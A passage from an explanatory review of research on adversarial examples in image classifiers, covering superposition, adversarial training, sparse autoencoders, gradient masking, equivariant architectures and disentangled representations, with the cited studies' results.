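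In the first version of the paper, the transformer was trained normally and then frozen while the bottleneck was trained. Accuracy was 81 per cent with ten dimensions and 54 per cent with two. When the bottleneck was narrower, attacks succeeded on a larger share of the images that the network had classified correctly, and more attacks transferred between networks. Perturbations made for the narrow networks shifted the original transformer's scores in a similar pattern but did not change its answers. So the attacks used a sensitivity that the transformer already had, and compression made it large enough to change the answers.

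For the revised version, they trained a larger transformer together with its bottleneck. They also tested it on ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects. The last column divides the accuracy under attack by the accuracy on the original images:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Accuracy | Under attack (L∞, 2/255) | With ordinary corruption | Share of accuracy that survives the attack |
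|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 15% |

Stevinson and colleagues noted the contrast between the third and fourth columns. Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under attack hardly changes. They concluded that adversarial fragility is not just a side effect of too little capacity.

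That seems right, but the same figures count against superposition as the main cause. With ten dimensions the classes no longer need to overlap, yet the network is about as easy to fool as with two. Robustness as a share of ordinary accuracy is even slightly lower, the opposite of the trend in the first version. The attack may have been so strong that it left little room for differences, and a smaller attack budget might reveal some.

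For each attack, the researchers recorded the effects on classes other than the original and the target, in both the bottleneck and the input. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. Interference between classes thus largely accounts for the form of the attacks when the layer is crowded, but hardly does when it isn't, and attackers then seem to find another way.

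As expected, the classes overlapped less with more dimensions. In ResNet-50 and in MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention layers, the average absolute cosine between the ten CIFAR-10 classes fell from about 0.6 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten. Ten directions in the harmless arrangement, the counterpart of the three at 120°, would have cosines of −1/9, or about 0.11 in absolute value.

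The "other way" could still be superposition, because the bottleneck doesn't measure the features in a classifier's earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues report that superposition can arise without a bottleneck when training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They also made a first attempt to examine CLIP's features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to split a layer's activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. These turned 768 dimensions into 49,152 features. When they replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, most attacks still worked. In three of the four layers tested, accuracy on the attacked images rose only from 0 to 1 or 2 per cent. In the last layer it rose to 11 per cent, but accuracy on the original images fell from 100 to 86 per cent. The autoencoder's features therefore seem to carry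 most of the disturbance, but it is unknown whether the attack reaches them through overlapping directions.

### A fragile network with perpendicular features

Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong, since three features at 120° to one another are in superposition but add no adversarial weakness. Their experiments show that superposition can produce adversarial examples in a network with no other fault. The first version of the paper supports "not necessary" with the example of a network that adds numbers.

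The task is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number P, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The input for each number is a list of P values, with a 1 in the position of that number and 0 everywhere else. The network learned to convert each number n into waves, cos(ωn) and sin(ωn), for a few frequencies ω. It then combined the waves of two numbers with the usual formula for the cosine of a sum:

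cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

The network got every sum right, and it stored the waves in perpendicular directions. But small changes spread over all P positions of the list for one of the two numbers made it give the wrong answer. The changes that worked were waves with the frequencies the network used, and none of them worked on networks that had learned different frequencies.

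The researchers could then construct an attack from the frequencies alone, without gradients. For the sum 0 + 0, this attack needed a length of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for a change to a single position. This is a better example of the third test than the linear network was, because the prediction came from understanding the network's method. The paper calls the weakness "algorithmic brittleness" because the method depends on reading precise values and goes wrong when they shift.

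A small perturbation is enough because its effects add up across the list. Suppose an attacker adds s·cos(ωn) at every position n. The network computes the cosine by multiplying the value at each position by cos(ωn) and summing, so the result changes by the sum of s·cos²(ωn), which is sP/2. The perturbation's length is only s√(P/2). With P = 100, a perturbation of length 0.14 therefore shifts the cosine by 1, which is the difference between the cosine for zero and the cosine for a number a quarter of the way round the clock. This is the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues again, and it doesn't require features to overlap.

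The researchers also trained the network with a method that aims to guarantee correct answers when perturbations stay within a set limit. At the largest limit they report, a change of 0.005 to every position, robust accuracy rose from 0 to 85 per cent. Larger perturbations still fooled the network through the same frequencies.

This network, like the linear classifiers of 2013 and 2014, is strong evidence that entanglement is not the source of all adversarial examples. It also has hidden layers, which those classifiers lacked, and researchers understand its method well. The network applies all its frequencies to every sum, so it is not fractured as Kumar and colleagues define the term, which is using separate mechanisms in different contexts. A defender of FER might call it fractured because several frequencies help to compute the same sum, but this redundancy offers some protection, since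 an attacker has to disturb more than one frequency.

### Does superposition come from FER?

The small networks support a modest version of Stanley's claim. Inputs unrelated to two classes affect which of the two the network favors, and attackers can exploit this. That influence fits Kumar and colleagues' definition of entanglement, but whether it counts as evidence about FER depends on what causes superposition.

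Kumar and colleagues think superposition probably follows from FER. If so, neurons that respond to several unrelated things are a sign of poor organisation, and a network that learned in a better way should have fewer of them.

Other researchers see superposition as a sensible way to save space. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theory of deep learning, calls such mixed neurons "not necessarily a training failure" and suggests that they may be an efficient code for a layer with too few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues likewise describe adversarial fragility as a possible by-product of compression rather than of flawed learning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and mixed neurons alone do not prove it.

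For the small networks, the second view is clearly right. Each class has a single direction for all its inputs, so nothing is fractured, and the directions overlap because there are too few dimensions. Even a perfectly unified and factored network would have to overlap its features to store that many. The trained skull network is probably the opposite case, since it became disorganised even though it had room for a clean solution.

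The two views also suggest different remedies. If the problem is too few dimensions, better training will not remove it, but adding dimensions might. Adding them may not help large models, though, because these seem to use extra dimensions to learn more features. Stevinson and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders need larger sets of features for larger models.

Fracture might still make networks more vulnerable by increasing the number of features. A network that stores "wheel" separately for cars, buses and bicycles needs three directions instead of one. If it did this with every concept and had no extra dimensions, attacks would be about 1.7 times shorter under the √(k/m) rule. None of these experiments included a fractured concept, so the idea is untested. One could test it by presenting the same classes in two contexts in the largest-sum task, then comparing a network that uses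 one direction per class with one that uses a separate direction for each class in each context. The result is uncertain because separate copies that work at the same time can also protect a network, as the frequencies did in the addition task.

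## What adversarial training does to representations

Most of the experiments on small networks changed the representation and then measured how easy the network was to fool. Test 2 instead starts by making a network robust, usually by adversarial training, and then checks whether its representation has become cleaner. Adversarial training makes features easier for people to recognise, and in one theoretical model it removes a small flaw that ordinary training leaves in the neurons. Its effect on superposition varies, apparently with the network's capacity relative to its task.

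### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on labelled images. Adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the loss on the worst altered version of each image within a budget ε:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand that attack. Finding the exact maximum takes too long in a large network, so training runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights. Ten attack steps are common on CIFAR-10, and with them each training step takes about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

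In the two-pixel example from the discussion of Rutt's "cancellations", the scores (a + b)/2 and (a + b)/2 + 50(a − b) are equal on every training picture, so ordinary training favours neither. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can move the first score by at most 0.02 and the second by as much as 2, so adversarial training strongly favours the first.

The example also shows that a positive result on test 2 would be weak evidence, because adversarial training penalises steepness directly, even in a classifier with no fractured concepts to repair.

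### Features that people can recognise

The best-known evidence that robust networks have cleaner representations comes from *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, mainly on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "fish". It defines a network's representation R(x) as the activity in its second-to-last layer.

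In the first experiment, they took two unrelated photographs and altered one until its representation matched the other's:

minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

With an ordinary network, the altered photograph usually still looked like x₁, even though its representation was almost the same as that of x₂. Using a robust network made the photograph look like x₂, even when x₂ belonged to a class absent from the training data.

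The second experiment altered an image to activate a single unit as strongly as possible. In the ordinary network, this produced patterns that mean nothing to a person, while in the robust network it produced recognisable ones, such as stripes. A given unit in the robust network produced the same theme whatever the starting image, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also showed that theme.

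Both experiments use gradients to search for pixel changes, as an attack does. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to small changes found this way, so the recognisable images might show only that the network is robust. Engstrom and colleagues partly answer this objection. To get close to the target's representation in a robust network, they had to change the photograph by much more than the budget used in training, so the training had altered the representation well beyond the small neighbourhoods it directly controlled.

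Adversarial training makes the representations more meaningful, but not necessarily less fractured or entangled. A network could still have five units that clearly represent stripes, each used for different animals. The experiments also did not include a test like the weight sweeps on the skull networks, which would show whether changing one concept disturbs another.

Recognisable features also don't guarantee that a network divides images into classes the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four highly robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair, they used an image generator to make pictures that one classifier labelled, say, "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

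The four classifiers agreed with individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0 to 86.8 per cent accuracy. The classifiers' average had to be 50 per cent because the two in each pair always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The informative result is that none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others.

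A fairer comparison tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. So robust networks share some of people's categories but differ from people more than people differ from each other. This limits what one can infer from features that look meaningful, though a well-organised network could in principle use categories that people find strange.

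### Small mixtures left in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offered a mathematical account of what adversarial training repairs. In their model, an input is a combination of a few features out of many:

x = Mz + ξ

The d columns of M are the directions of the features, z lists how strongly each feature is present, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries in z are nonzero. The correct label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w*. The learner is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

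Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training gives many of the neurons weights of roughly this form, up to scale:

neuron for feature j ≈ M_j + (k/d) × (sum of w*_i M_i over all other features i)

The first part is the pure feature, and the second is a "dense mixture", a faint trace of every other feature. The mixture builds up because its direction is correlated with the correct answer on average, so each step of gradient descent adds a little of it. Ordinary inputs contain too few features to make the mixture matter, so ordinary training does little to remove it.

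A rough calculation shows why the mixture is dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 features, a typical input has length 1 and contains 28 of them, and every weight in w* is 1. Each neuron then carries 0.0028 of every other feature. In a typical input, the 28 features have random signs and strengths of about 0.19, so the mixture changes a neuron's sum by only about 0.003.

An attacker can instead add 0.001 of each of the 10,000 features, a perturbation of length 0.1. The mixture now shifts each neuron by 0.028. If 28 neurons are active, one for each feature present, the network's output shifts by about 0.8, compared with a typical output of around 1. Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would shift the output by only 0.03. These figures are illustrative because they leave out constants that the theorem does not specify.

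The theorems make three claims about this setting:

- An ordinarily trained network gets almost every input right but has almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and a penalty on large weights.
- The same perturbation direction works on independently trained networks, because it depends on the data and not on the random starting weights.
- Further training on adversarial examples makes the network almost perfectly robust within a stated budget, while changing only a vanishing share of its weights (measured by squared length).

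Allen-Zhu and Li call this last process "feature purification". They also found signs of it in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the ResNet's robust accuracy from 0 to over 42 per cent but barely changed the direction of most neurons' weights.

Of the older results, this is probably the closest to Stanley's remark. A neuron that should respond to one feature responds slightly to all of them, which fits the definition of entanglement. The paper attributes this to gradient descent combined with the structure of the data, and notes that for some other kinds of data, ordinary training finds the most robust solution by itself. Superposition is not the cause, because the features in the model are perpendicular and there are no more of them than there are dimensions.

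Allen-Zhu and Li's account does not involve fracture, and their proof depends on a simplified network whose output weights stay fixed and whose thresholds follow a preset schedule. It also depends on how they define the correct label after an attack. In the noiseless case, adding a little of every feature can change the sign of the weighted sum that defines the label. Allen-Zhu and Li count the label as unchanged because no real input in their model contains features that weak, so they treat the additions as noise. That is reasonable, but Stevinson and colleagues recalculated the correct answer after every attack in their largest-sum task.

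### Adversarial training in toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition in networks where they could measure it. They used Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions of the network, from one in which every feature was always present to one in which each was present 10 per cent of the time. As in the original experiment, sparser features led to more superposition. To measure fragility, they added a little noise to each input and took one step along the gradient, keeping the perturbation within the limit Elhage and colleagues had used. They then compared the resulting error with that of the network whose features were always present.

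Fragility rose with superposition, except for the dip at opposite pairs mentioned earlier. The original 2022 attack, which targets one output at a time, produced no dip, and the correlation between superposition and fragility was about 0.99. The dip therefore depends on how one measures the damage as well as on the geometry.

Sparser data also change the task, which could bias the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that any such bias should work against their result, since fewer active features leave fewer active ReLU units for an attack to pass through. That seems plausible but is hard to verify.

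The second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the data the same and changing the training. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks for 150,000 steps on an equal mix of original and adversarial inputs. At a given level of sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to fool than ordinarily trained ones. In the pair they examined most closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Adversarial inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary network but few in the robust one.

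This is the clearest positive result for test 2, because the researchers knew all the features and could read the overlaps directly from the weights. But the robust networks were often harder to fool than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others, which would fit the harmless arrangements described earlier. Adversarial training may also help in ways unrelated to superposition, such as by changing the biases.

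### Reconstruction error as a proxy

Gorton and Lewis studied real classifiers using ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means ordinary training. They could not count the true features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the network's four main stages. Each autoencoder reconstructed a stage's activity using at most 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. For a given number of features, reconstruction error was smaller in more robust classifiers.

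Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition. A layer that packs in more features gives the autoencoder more to learn, and features whose directions overlap are hard for it to separate. They rescaled the activity beforehand so that simple differences in size would not affect the result, and they could not think of another change that would lower the error.

Adversarial training could lower an autoencoder's error without reducing superposition if it reduced the number of features present at once. For example, a layer with 100 dimensions and 100 perpendicular features has no superposition, but if 50 of those features are present in each image, an autoencoder limited to 32 features per image must leave out at least 18. If adversarial training taught the network to ignore fine detail, so that only 25 features were present in each image, the error could fall to zero without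 any change in how much the features overlap.

Such a change is quite likely in robust classifiers, because small details are the easiest for an attacker to alter. The activity might also vary along fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct regardless of its geometry. Measuring the angles between the autoencoder's features would help, though those features may not match the network's true features.

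A further experiment counted how many autoencoder features an image activates. PGD raised the average from 126 to 351 in the last stage and by 12 to 39 per cent in the earlier stages. The single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only from 126 to 128 in the last stage. The PGD result fits Gorton and Lewis's expectation that an attack exploiting interference would activate many features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also activate more features for any unfamiliar pattern of activity. Pushing the activity equally far in a random direction and counting again would be a useful control.

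### More features in roomier networks

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if superposition makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, they found that it did in some networks, but that the number of features rose in others.

Their measure also begins with a sparse autoencoder. They add up how strongly each of its features is active over many inputs and express this as a share pᵢ of the total. They then compute an effective number of features F from the entropy of the shares and divide it by the number of neurons N:

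F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), ψ = F/N

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6, because the rarely used features count for less. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a ψ above 1.

In 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the superposition visible in the weights. But its absolute count depends on the autoencoder's size and settings, so the paper recommends using it only to compare networks under identical conditions.

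In the main experiment, they applied adversarial training of increasing strength to simple fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18. The tasks had two to ten classes and came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They measured F on both original and attacked images.

| Networks | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Up to twice as many |
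| Ten classes, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| One layer of 8 units or filters, MNIST | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One layer of 512 units or 64 filters, MNIST | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

When the researchers cut ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the growth in the late layers disappeared. They describe two regimes. In "scarcity", the task is hard for the size of the network, and robust training makes the network drop features. In "abundance", the network has spare capacity, and it adds features that may help defend it.

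The overall trends are statistically strong, but the details are less consistent. With three classes, weak adversarial training often raised the number of features, while stronger training lowered it. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. The first layer lost the most features in fully connected networks, but the second layer lost the most in convolutional networks. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

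### Do the two studies conflict?

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gorton and Lewis's toy models had to fit 100 features into 20 units, so capacity was scarce by design. Their ResNet18s had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which probably left little spare capacity too. Bereska and colleagues found an increase in the late layers of a similar network, but on a task with ten classes. If their account is right, Gorton and Lewis saw a decrease because they studied only networks with little spare capacity.

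The two studies also measured different things in real classifiers. The autoencoder's error depends on how many features are active in each image, while F depends on how evenly the network uses its features over the whole dataset. Suppose each image activates 10 of 20 equally common features in one layer. An autoencoder limited to eight active features per image reconstructs the layer's activations imperfectly, and F is 20. In another layer, each image activates one of 100 equally common features. The autoencoder can reconstruct these activations perfectly, yet F is 100. If adversarial training turned the first layer into the second, Gorton and Lewis would report less superposition, and Bereska and colleagues would report five times as many features.

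The general claim is still disputed. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, in which case making a network robust would mean giving up some of its capacity. The abundance regime fits poorly with that view, because networks became more robust as their effective features multiplied, but it doesn't refute it. The published increases are relative to each network's starting point, so a wide layer could gain features and still have fewer than one per neuron, which leaves enough room to keep them all perpendicular. Even with more than one per neuron, the network might arrange the features so that their overlaps are harmless. Testing this would require measuring the overlaps, which F does not do.

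Stanley's proposal is more about how a network organises its features than how many it has. A program with a thousand separate functions, each defined once, is better organised than one with ten functions mixed together. More features could mean that a robust network has separated concepts that used to interfere, or that it has stored extra copies of the same concept, which would be closer to fracture. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one autoencoder jointly on an ordinary and a robust network to see whether the robust one modifies the old features or replaces them. That might settle whether the extra features are separated concepts or copies, at least for features the autoencoder can find.

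### How robust are the best classifiers?

Adversarial training has improved robustness a great deal without solving the problem. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks. In July 2026, the best results under L∞ limits were:

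| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Robust accuracy of the best entry | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Its accuracy on original images | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Best ordinary classifier on original images | 99.5% | 91.0% |

The newest entries on the leaderboard were from 2024, which suggests that progress on this benchmark has slowed or that researchers have lost interest in it. Part of the gap in accuracy on unaltered images arises because robust and ordinary classifiers often have different designs. Adversarially trained classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

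This loss of accuracy complicates test 2. If a robust network has a simpler representation than an ordinary one, that may be partly because the robust network recognises less. A fair comparison would include an ordinary network with the same reduced accuracy, perhaps one whose training was stopped early.

More computing power makes adversarially trained networks more robust, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, reached a robust accuracy of 74 per cent, and fitted formulas to predict what larger runs would achieve. In these formulas, robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best network.

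People seem to have the same limit. In a small study, participants gave the original label to only about 90 per cent of the images that AutoAttack had altered. The attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer fitted, as with a blurry "horse" that had become unrecognisable. The benchmark still counts a model as wrong if it doesn't give these images their original labels, so a score of 75 per cent is closer to human performance than it appears.

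Larger models also do better in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), where a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. But this average covers random perturbations, masks and common image corruptions, so it is weak evidence of robustness to the worst small perturbation an attacker could find.

Small pixel changes can very probably still mislead the multimodal models of 2026, which take in images as well as text. These models also process images with neural networks, and no known training method has made even a CIFAR-10 classifier fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues worried in 2024 that making such large models robust might be impractical, given how much compute adversarial training takes on small images. Larger models and more varied training data may well make attacks harder, particularly for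 someone without access to the weights, but there is little reason to expect them to remove the weakness.

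## Attempts to make representations cleaner

Stanley accepted the prediction in Test 1, that cleaner networks are harder to fool than other networks of equal accuracy. The most direct way to check it is to clean up a network's representation and then attack the network. Several groups have done something close to this, though mostly for other reasons and usually for only one of the two faults.

### Unified factored organizers

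Sheppard and colleagues have the method that comes closest to what Stanley has in mind. They train two networks together. The main network learns its task as usual. The second, the unified factored organizer (UFO), is an autoencoder that squeezes the main network's activity through a bottleneck of two to four numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The main network then minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

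so training favours activity that a very small network can describe. The researchers first rescale the activity to a fixed variance. Otherwise the main network could lower the error simply by shrinking its activity.

The autoencoder might also adapt to irregular activity instead of discouraging it. To prevent this, Sheppard and colleagues update it only on the examples it already reconstructs best. In most of their experiments, this is a tenth of the examples by the later stages of training.

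They first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. With a UFO, the neuron images were more symmetrical and more often resembled parts of the butterfly. The results varied with the random starting weights, and even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than an ordinary network.

The second experiment used division modulo 97, a form of clock-style arithmetic like the earlier addition task. Small transformers trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems learn those quickly but take much longer to solve the other half, a delay known as grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps before a network solved 99 per cent of the unseen problems. All the networks also used weight decay. Attention weights control how much a transformer draws on each position in its input.

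| Added to weight decay | Median steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1 |
| UFO on single hidden neurons | 48,000 | 2.0 |
| UFO on whole layers of neurons | 31,000 | 3.2 |
| UFO on whole layers of attention weights | 13,000 | 7.5 |
| UFO on single attention weights | 8,000 | 12.3 |
| Random, untrained autoencoder on whole layers of attention weights | 33,000 | 3.0 |

The last row suggests that part of the benefit comes from forcing activity into a few dimensions, whether or not the autoencoder has learned anything about good representations.

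Sheppard and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on any of these networks, so the nearest available method has not undergone Stanley's test. They do mention that a related regulariser from 2020, which used a linear auxiliary model, improved robustness.

It is hard to guess how well a UFO would work. The addition network that stored its waves in perpendicular directions was about as regular as a network can be, and small changes to its input still fooled it. A UFO also cannot detect fragility that comes only from the output weights. In the two-pixel example of Rutt's "cancellations", suppose one hidden neuron copies a and another copies b. The output can be the safe score, 0.5a + 0.5b, or the fragile one, 50.5a − 49.5b. The hidden neurons do the same thing in both networks, so the autoencoder reconstructs them equally well. The UFO therefore would not discourage the large weights in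 the second network, although weight decay would.

### Robustness that comes from a weak attack

Many of the robustness figures for networks with cleaner representations come from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD), attacks that need a usable gradient. A network without a usable gradient can resist these attacks and still be fragile.

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change which score is highest for any image, so the classifier has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. But a 2-point lead for "cow" becomes a 200-point lead, and the probability of the next class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, which makes the gradient of the loss zero, so neither attack has a direction to follow. Measured robustness could therefore rise a great deal even though the classifier's answer is the same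 for every image.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two networks trained on voting data whose confidence had reached exactly 0 or 1, so their gradients vanished. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows the opposite problem in a defended classifier. It plots the classifier's loss around an image, and the surface is so spiky that simple gradient descent gets stuck in local minima. Researchers call both problems gradient masking.

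AutoAttack reduces the risk because one of its loss functions does not depend on the overall size of the scores, and one of its four attacks, Square, uses no gradients. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), testing new defences with AutoAttack has become an unwritten rule. However, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) points out that AutoAttack does not certify that a network is robust.

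### Building in symmetry

A network is fractured if it recognises an upright cat with one mechanism and a cat lying on its side with another. Building rotation into the architecture can rule out this fracture. In a rotation-equivariant convolutional layer, the network learns each filter once and applies it in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, so rotating the image rotates the layer's output.

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding equivariant branches makes small convolutional networks harder to fool without adversarial training. Some of their networks combined an ordinary branch with a rotation-equivariant branch, a scale-equivariant branch (which processes the image at several sizes), or both. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PGD with a budget of 0.01 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 2.5 per cent. Accuracy under the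 same attack was 24.7 per cent with the rotation branch, 21.3 per cent with the scale branch and 29.6 per cent with both.

They also built a ten-layer network in which every convolution was rotation-equivariant, and compared it with an ordinary network that had gone through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was:

| Largest change to any value | Equivariant, ordinary training | Not equivariant, adversarial training |
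|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| 0.02 | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| 0.03 | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 37.8% | 42.1% |

This result is probably too good to be true, though it would strongly support Stanley's prediction if it held up. A budget of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255, at which ordinary training normally leaves a network with almost no robust accuracy, yet here a change of architecture nearly matched adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD. At a budget of 0.10, the equivariant network's accuracy was 44.9 per cent under FGSM but 12.5 per cent under PGD, and AutoAttack might lower it much further. Their tables also leave out accuracy on unaltered images, so readers cannot tell whether the networks being compared were equally accurate on them.

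The benefit was also inconsistent. When the researchers attacked images that already had blur, noise or other corruptions, the design with only a rotation branch beside the ordinary one scored 13.6 per cent at a budget of 0.01, compared with 7.3 per cent for the ordinary network. The other three symmetric designs scored about 3 per cent, including the combination of rotation and scale that had done best on uncorrupted images.

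Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why symmetry should help, but I think it supports less than they conclude from it.

They prove that a rotation-equivariant network is equally steep at an image and at each of its rotated copies. It can still be very steep at all of them, just as the hand-built |x| network can have a slope of 1,000 and stay symmetric. They acknowledge that such networks remain sensitive to perturbations that do not follow the symmetry, and an attacker has no reason to avoid those perturbations.

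Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues had earlier found a trade-off in *Can We Have It All?* (2021). Equivariant networks trained on images with larger random rotations coped better with rotation but were easier to fool with small pixel changes. Stronger adversarial training made the networks cope less well with rotation.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an example of how symmetry can make a classifier easier to attack. One class is a grey image with a single white dot, and the other is a grey image with a single black dot. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. If a linear classifier looks only at the pixel where the dot is, an attacker needs a change of length 1 to fool it. If its answer must stay the same wherever the dot is, all its weights have to be equal, so it can only add up the pixels. An attacker can then bring the white-dot image's sum from 1 to 0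 by darkening each of its d pixels by 1/d. This change has length 1/√d, or 0.036 for an image of 784 pixels.

The second classifier is tidier because it treats every position alike, but it is 28 times easier to fool. A symmetrical classifier does not have to be this fragile. A nonlinear one could add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels, which also ignores position, and fooling it would take a change of length 0.71. Robustness therefore depends on which symmetrical solution the network learns, and training may well produce a fragile one.

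Turnbull and Čevora (2023) argue informally in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* that the symmetries of images create instability. Every shifted copy of a picture must keep the picture's label, and one of those copies may lie closer to a picture of another class than the original does. But they estimate that the affected share of all possible images shrinks towards zero as resolution rises, so their argument is weak support for the trade-off.

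### Disentangled features under attack

Work on entanglement mostly concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are not classifiers. A VAE encodes an image as a short list of numbers, called latents, with some random noise, and decodes the list back into an image. An attacker alters the input slightly so that the VAE reconstructs a different image that the attacker has chosen.

Disentangling methods add a penalty for latents that depend on one another. A common version penalises the total correlation,

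KL( q(z₁, …, z_m) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(z_m) )

Here q is the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset, and the KL divergence measures how far q is from what it would be if the latents were independent. The divergence is zero if they are independent and large if, say, one latent duplicates another.

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) found in *Disentangling Improves VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* that VAEs trained with a disentangling penalty resisted several known attacks better than ordinary ones. That agrees with Stanley's prediction, but the penalty also made the reconstructions worse, which is the equivalent of a classifier losing accuracy. Poor reconstruction can produce robustness by itself, because a VAE that reconstructs the same grey blur from every input can't be fooled. The researchers then applied the penalty to VAEs with several layers of latents, which recovered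 much of the quality and kept the robustness.

These results are encouraging but hard to apply to classifiers. Statistical independence also only roughly matches what Kumar and colleagues mean by "factored". For example, cows and grass often appear together in photographs, and a good representation would encode them separately without treating them as unrelated.

*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared classifier features that respond to one kind of thing with features that respond to several. The single-meaning features did better with noisy inputs, wrong training labels, few training examples and unfamiliar types of image. None of these conditions involves perturbations optimised by an attacker, and researchers have known since 2013 that performance on random noise is a poor guide to performance on such perturbations.

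*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) ranks neurons by their importance to each class and suppresses the less important ones while the network classifies an image, without changing the learned weights. This should limit interference from unrelated features. The method made an adversarially trained ResNet18 more robust, even against a strengthened AutoAttack, with only a marginal drop in accuracy. Attacks without access to the network's gradients did more damage to two rival defences than AutoAttack did. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, since an attacker who knows more should never do worse.

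Most of the base network's robustness in that comparison came from adversarial training. The result therefore suggests that reducing interference can add a little robustness, but it doesn't show how much it could add without adversarial training.

### A different meaning of "entangled"

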